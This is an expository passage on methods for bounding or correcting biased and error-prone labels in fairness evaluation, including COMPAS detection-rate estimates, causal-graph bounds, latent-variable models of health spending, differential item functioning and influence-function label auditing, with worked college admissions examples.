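Some methods estimate the detection rate from the records themselves by assuming that errors are random within each group and that some kinds of people are certain to have the outcome. If the college's strongest group B applicants always succeed but only 40 per cent of them have a recorded success, the detection rate must be 40 per cent, and the group's recorded success rate of 20 per cent implies a true rate of 50 per cent. But if those applicants succeed only 80 per cent of the time, the detection rate is 50 per cent and the group's true success rate is 40 per cent.

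Fogliato and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data. With one type of model, they estimated that arrests missed 13 per cent of white reoffenders and 7 per cent of Black reoffenders. When they also assumed that every defendant is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, the same type of model gave 55 and 44 per cent. They attribute the difference to false assumptions and models that predicted poorly. Most risk data include no defendants whose outcome is certain, so these estimates are not a safe substitute for a defensible limit.

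Comparing how common a condition is in two groups requires less than estimating how common it is in each. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) presents PURPLE, a method for estimating how common an underreported condition is in one group relative to another. It assumes that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition in both groups, and that diagnoses go missing at random within each group. If people with the same symptoms are diagnosed at different rates in the two groups, the difference must then come from detection. If those rates are in a ratio of 60 to 40, so are the detection rates. Overall diagnosis rates of 30 and 20 per cent would then mean that the condition was equally common in both groups, though it could affect 50 per cent of each group or 35 per cent of each. The result depends mainly on the assumption about symptoms, which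 cannot be confirmed from the diagnoses alone.

### Bounds for several biases at once

Fogliato and colleagues derived their formulas by hand for one kind of error. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated the work and covered three kinds of bias:

- Proxy label bias, the kind that Fogliato and colleagues studied.
- Selection bias, where the data leave some people out. A bank, for example, sees repayments only from people to whom it lent money.
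- Bias from an institution's other policies. If the bank charges one group higher interest, more of that group may default, and the defaults then seem to justify lending to it less.

About 60 per cent of the standard fairness datasets they examined had all three.

The user first draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and sets a limit on the bias, such as at most 5 per cent of labels being wrong. The method needs only each person's group, outcome and prediction. Each of these must take a limited number of values, so one variable can depend on another in only a finite number of ways. A yes-or-no prediction, for instance, can depend on membership of one of two groups in four ways: always yes, always no, yes only for group A, or yes only for group B. Every causal model that fits the graph can therefore be written as a list of how common each such pattern is. A solver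 searches the lists that fit both the records and the limit for the highest and lowest possible values of a fairness measure. It discards regions that cannot contain the extreme value, so its bounds are valid even if it stops early.

The method reproduced the earlier COMPAS bounds exactly. When Fawkes and colleagues added the assumption that errors depend only on a person's group and true outcome, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value, the recorded rate. Equal opportunity works under random flips because of the same property. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can make a result look far more certain than it is, and advise running the analysis with few assumptions first.

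With few assumptions, though, the bounds can be useless. In one example, a model was trained on the Adult census data to satisfy equalized odds. When up to 5 per cent of labels could be wrong and up to 5 per cent of people could be missing, the upper bound on the gap between groups reached the highest value possible.

So little bias can do this partly because some groups are small. Suppose 200 of the college's 1,000 students belong to group B, 40 of them have a recorded success, and the model accepts 32 of those 40. The group's recorded true positive rate is 80 per cent. If those 32 students had actually failed, the group would have only eight true successes, all rejected, and a true positive rate of zero. Only 3.2 per cent of the college's labels would be wrong. The errors are unlikely to fall on exactly the students the model accepted, but a limit on the total number of errors does not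 rule this out.

Fawkes and colleagues then compared fairness measures on 14 datasets, using three types of model. Demographic parity, which ignores the label, was the most robust. Equalized odds was more fragile than equal false positive or false negative rates alone, because it takes the larger of the two gaps. Predictive parity, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same success rate in each group, was the most fragile on average. The order varied between datasets. Predictive parity among people with a positive prediction did worst on Adult and COMPAS. On the law school and student data, predictive parity among people with a negative prediction and equal false negative rates tended to do worst.

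This ranking is a poor reason to choose demographic parity, because equal acceptance rates don't show whether a college accepts able students from both groups equally often. The measures that do are fragile because they depend on which students are able, and the college doesn't know that.

### Several indicators of one construct

A second kind of outside information is more measures of the same thing, even if each is flawed. Suppose an admissions test, an interview and an essay all measure ability, with unrelated errors. Among group B's applicants, test and interview scores have a correlation of 0.48, test and essay 0.42, and interview and essay 0.56. The reliability of the test is then

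0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36.

This works because the correlation between any two measures is the product of their correlations with ability. The three pairs of measures therefore give three equations, which can be solved for the three unknown correlations with ability, here 0.6 for the test, 0.8 for the interview and 0.7 for the essay. The college can then repeat the calculation for group A to learn whether the test is noisier for one group, without observing ability.

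Yes-or-no labels work similarly. Three labels can combine in eight ways, and the shares of these combinations supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the true rate and each label's two error rates. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) builds on this idea and lets the error rates vary with a person's features. It still requires the labels' errors to be independent once the true outcome and those features are known. This is a strong assumption for labels from AI models, which may have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

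Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, tried this approach on the data from the health spending audit. They treated health as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly, and used eight indicators of it. These were total costs, avoidable costs, the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure and four laboratory tests. The journal version, *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (2021), sets out the procedure:

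1. Split the patients into a training half and a test half.
2. On the training half, estimate how race and the previous year's medical features predict latent health, and how latent health relates to the eight indicators.
3. In the test half, set every patient's race to Black.
4. Predict health from the adjusted data, so that patients who differ only in race get the same score.

For comparison, the researchers made the same adjustment to a model that predicted only costs. This only slightly reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score. With latent health as the label, most of that gap disappeared. This agrees with the audit's finding that the choice of label matters more than how a model treats race. But the test is partly circular, because the number of chronic conditions was one of the indicators that defined latent health.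 Comparing patients on a measure that the model had not used would have been a stronger test.

The method also assumes linear relationships, normally distributed errors and indicators that are related only through health. The last assumption is doubtful here because someone who finds it hard to see a doctor will have lower costs and fewer diagnoses, whatever their health. This shared error could lead the model to overestimate their health.

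### Whether each indicator behaves alike across groups

Correlations can reveal unequal noise, but not a shift. Test designers have studied shifts for decades under the name differential item functioning. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) defines this as people at the same level of the construct responding differently to an item depending on their group.

Boeschoten and colleagues tested whether race affected each indicator directly, as well as through health. Allowing a direct effect on costs significantly improved the model's fit. At the same level of health, care for white patients cost 21.9 per cent more than care for Black patients (uncertainty range 18.7 to 25.2 per cent). Avoidable costs were about 5 per cent higher for Black patients, which fits the audit's finding that they used more emergency care. White patients also had more recorded chronic conditions at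 the same estimated health. A note under the paper's table reverses these directions, but this must be an error because it contradicts the text on costs. Accounting for these differences did not make the risk scores fairer.

A test of this kind needs some indicators that are free of bias, known as anchors, because researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which indicators are biased. Suppose group B scores 10 points lower than group A on both the college's test and the essay, and 2 points lower in the interview, all on the same scale. If the interview is fair, the test and essay both understate group B's ability by 8 points. If the test and essay are fair, the interview favours group B by 8 points. If all three are biased, the groups may be equal in ability.

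Anchor-based tests are valid only if the anchors are unbiased, as *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out. Boeschoten and colleagues tested each indicator while treating the others as fair, so they assumed the count of conditions was unbiased when they tested costs, and assumed costs were unbiased when they tested the count. Both tests found bias, so each result contradicts the assumption behind the other test. The figure of 21.9 per cent is plausible because the audit found lower spending on Black patients using a simpler method, but the model alone would not establish it.

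Other methods choose the anchors automatically by looking for an explanation in which few items are biased. In the example, such a method would probably choose the test and the essay, because they agree. That choice would be wrong if both used vocabulary less familiar to group B. Wallin and Huang list widespread bias with no known anchors as an open problem.

### Searching for individual wrong labels

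None of these methods identifies which records are wrong. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, looked for them by estimating how each training example affects a model's mistakes. Let L be the model's loss, ∇ its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Giving slightly more weight to training example j changes the loss on test example k at a rate of

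−∇L(k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(j).

A positive score means that training example j makes the prediction for test example k worse. The researchers averaged each training example's scores over all the test examples that the model got wrong. A high average suggests that the training example's label is wrong.

A test of the method used handwritten fours and nines, with a random 20 per cent of the nines relabelled as fours. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90 per cent of the wrong labels and 0.4 per cent of the correct ones. With about 11,800 training images, that is roughly 1,070 real errors and 40 false alarms.

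The method worked less well on chest X-rays, where the researchers had changed 20 per cent of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs. Wrong labels tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels also had high scores. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. If half the images were originally positive, a random ten would include at least three wrong labels about 7 per cent of the time, so this case is weak evidence. The full calculation took too much computation for a network with 11 million parameters, so the researchers used only its last layer, which may have made the scores less reliable.

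The outside information here is a set of test labels that the user takes to be correct. If the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, a model that has learned the bias will appear to make few mistakes, so the method will have few to trace. The method also works by finding exceptions to a pattern, and there would be none if markers took 10 points off everyone in group B. Audits of segmentation labels worked less well for the same reason when all the women's outlines were wrong.

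### Writing the bias down as a program

*ProbLog4Fairness* uses an assumed mechanism. The user describes the bias in ProbLog, a programming language in which rules can have probabilities. One rule might be that a bank turns down 10 per cent of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay a loan. A neural network predicts the true outcome, and the program converts that prediction into a prediction of the recorded one. If h is the network's estimate of a student's chance of success, then

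chance of a recorded success = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f,

where m is the share of successes that the college misses and f the share of failures that it records as successes. Training compares this result with the record and adjusts the network. Afterwards the college discards the program and uses h. For a student with an even chance of success in a group where the college misses 60 per cent of successes and makes no errors in the other direction, the program predicts a recorded success 20 per cent of the time.

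The user has to supply m and f for each group. Learning them together with h would bring back the identification problem, because an h of 50 per cent with m at 60 per cent fits the records as well as an h of 20 per cent with m at zero. The paper suggests taking the values from earlier research or from a small sample with both true and recorded labels. It calculates that the college would need 184 true successes from the group to estimate m within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. By the same formula, the college would need 738 to estimate m within 5 points.

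In simulations with the correct values, the method did almost as well as training on the true labels. It also preserved real differences between groups, which the other corrections tried to remove. When the researchers supplied slightly wrong values, accuracy fell only a little. That is reassuring for yes-or-no decisions, but less so for estimates of how groups differ. If the detection rate is between 30 and 50 per cent and the recorded success rate is 20 per cent, the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 67 per cent.

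The method helped less with human errors. On the student records that people had labeled with a bias against men, it beat the other corrections but did not match training on the true labels. Simpler programs did better than the full one, including one that ignored the possibility that annotators had passed students who really failed. Only 149 students had failed, so the estimates of that error may have been too rough to help. On celebrity photographs, the researchers corrected labels for whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Allowing for errors related to smiling, blurred pictures and high cheekbones together worked much better than allowing for any one of them, so a program that describes only part of the bias may leave much of it in place. In both tests, the researchers estimated the error rates from correct labels that came with the data.

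A college could begin by re-examining only some of its recorded failures. If both groups succeed half the time, about 38 of every 100 recorded failures in group B are really successes. If the college instead detects 60 per cent of successes in both groups, about 17 are. A random sample of 100 of these failures would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart, provided that someone can still establish who succeeded.
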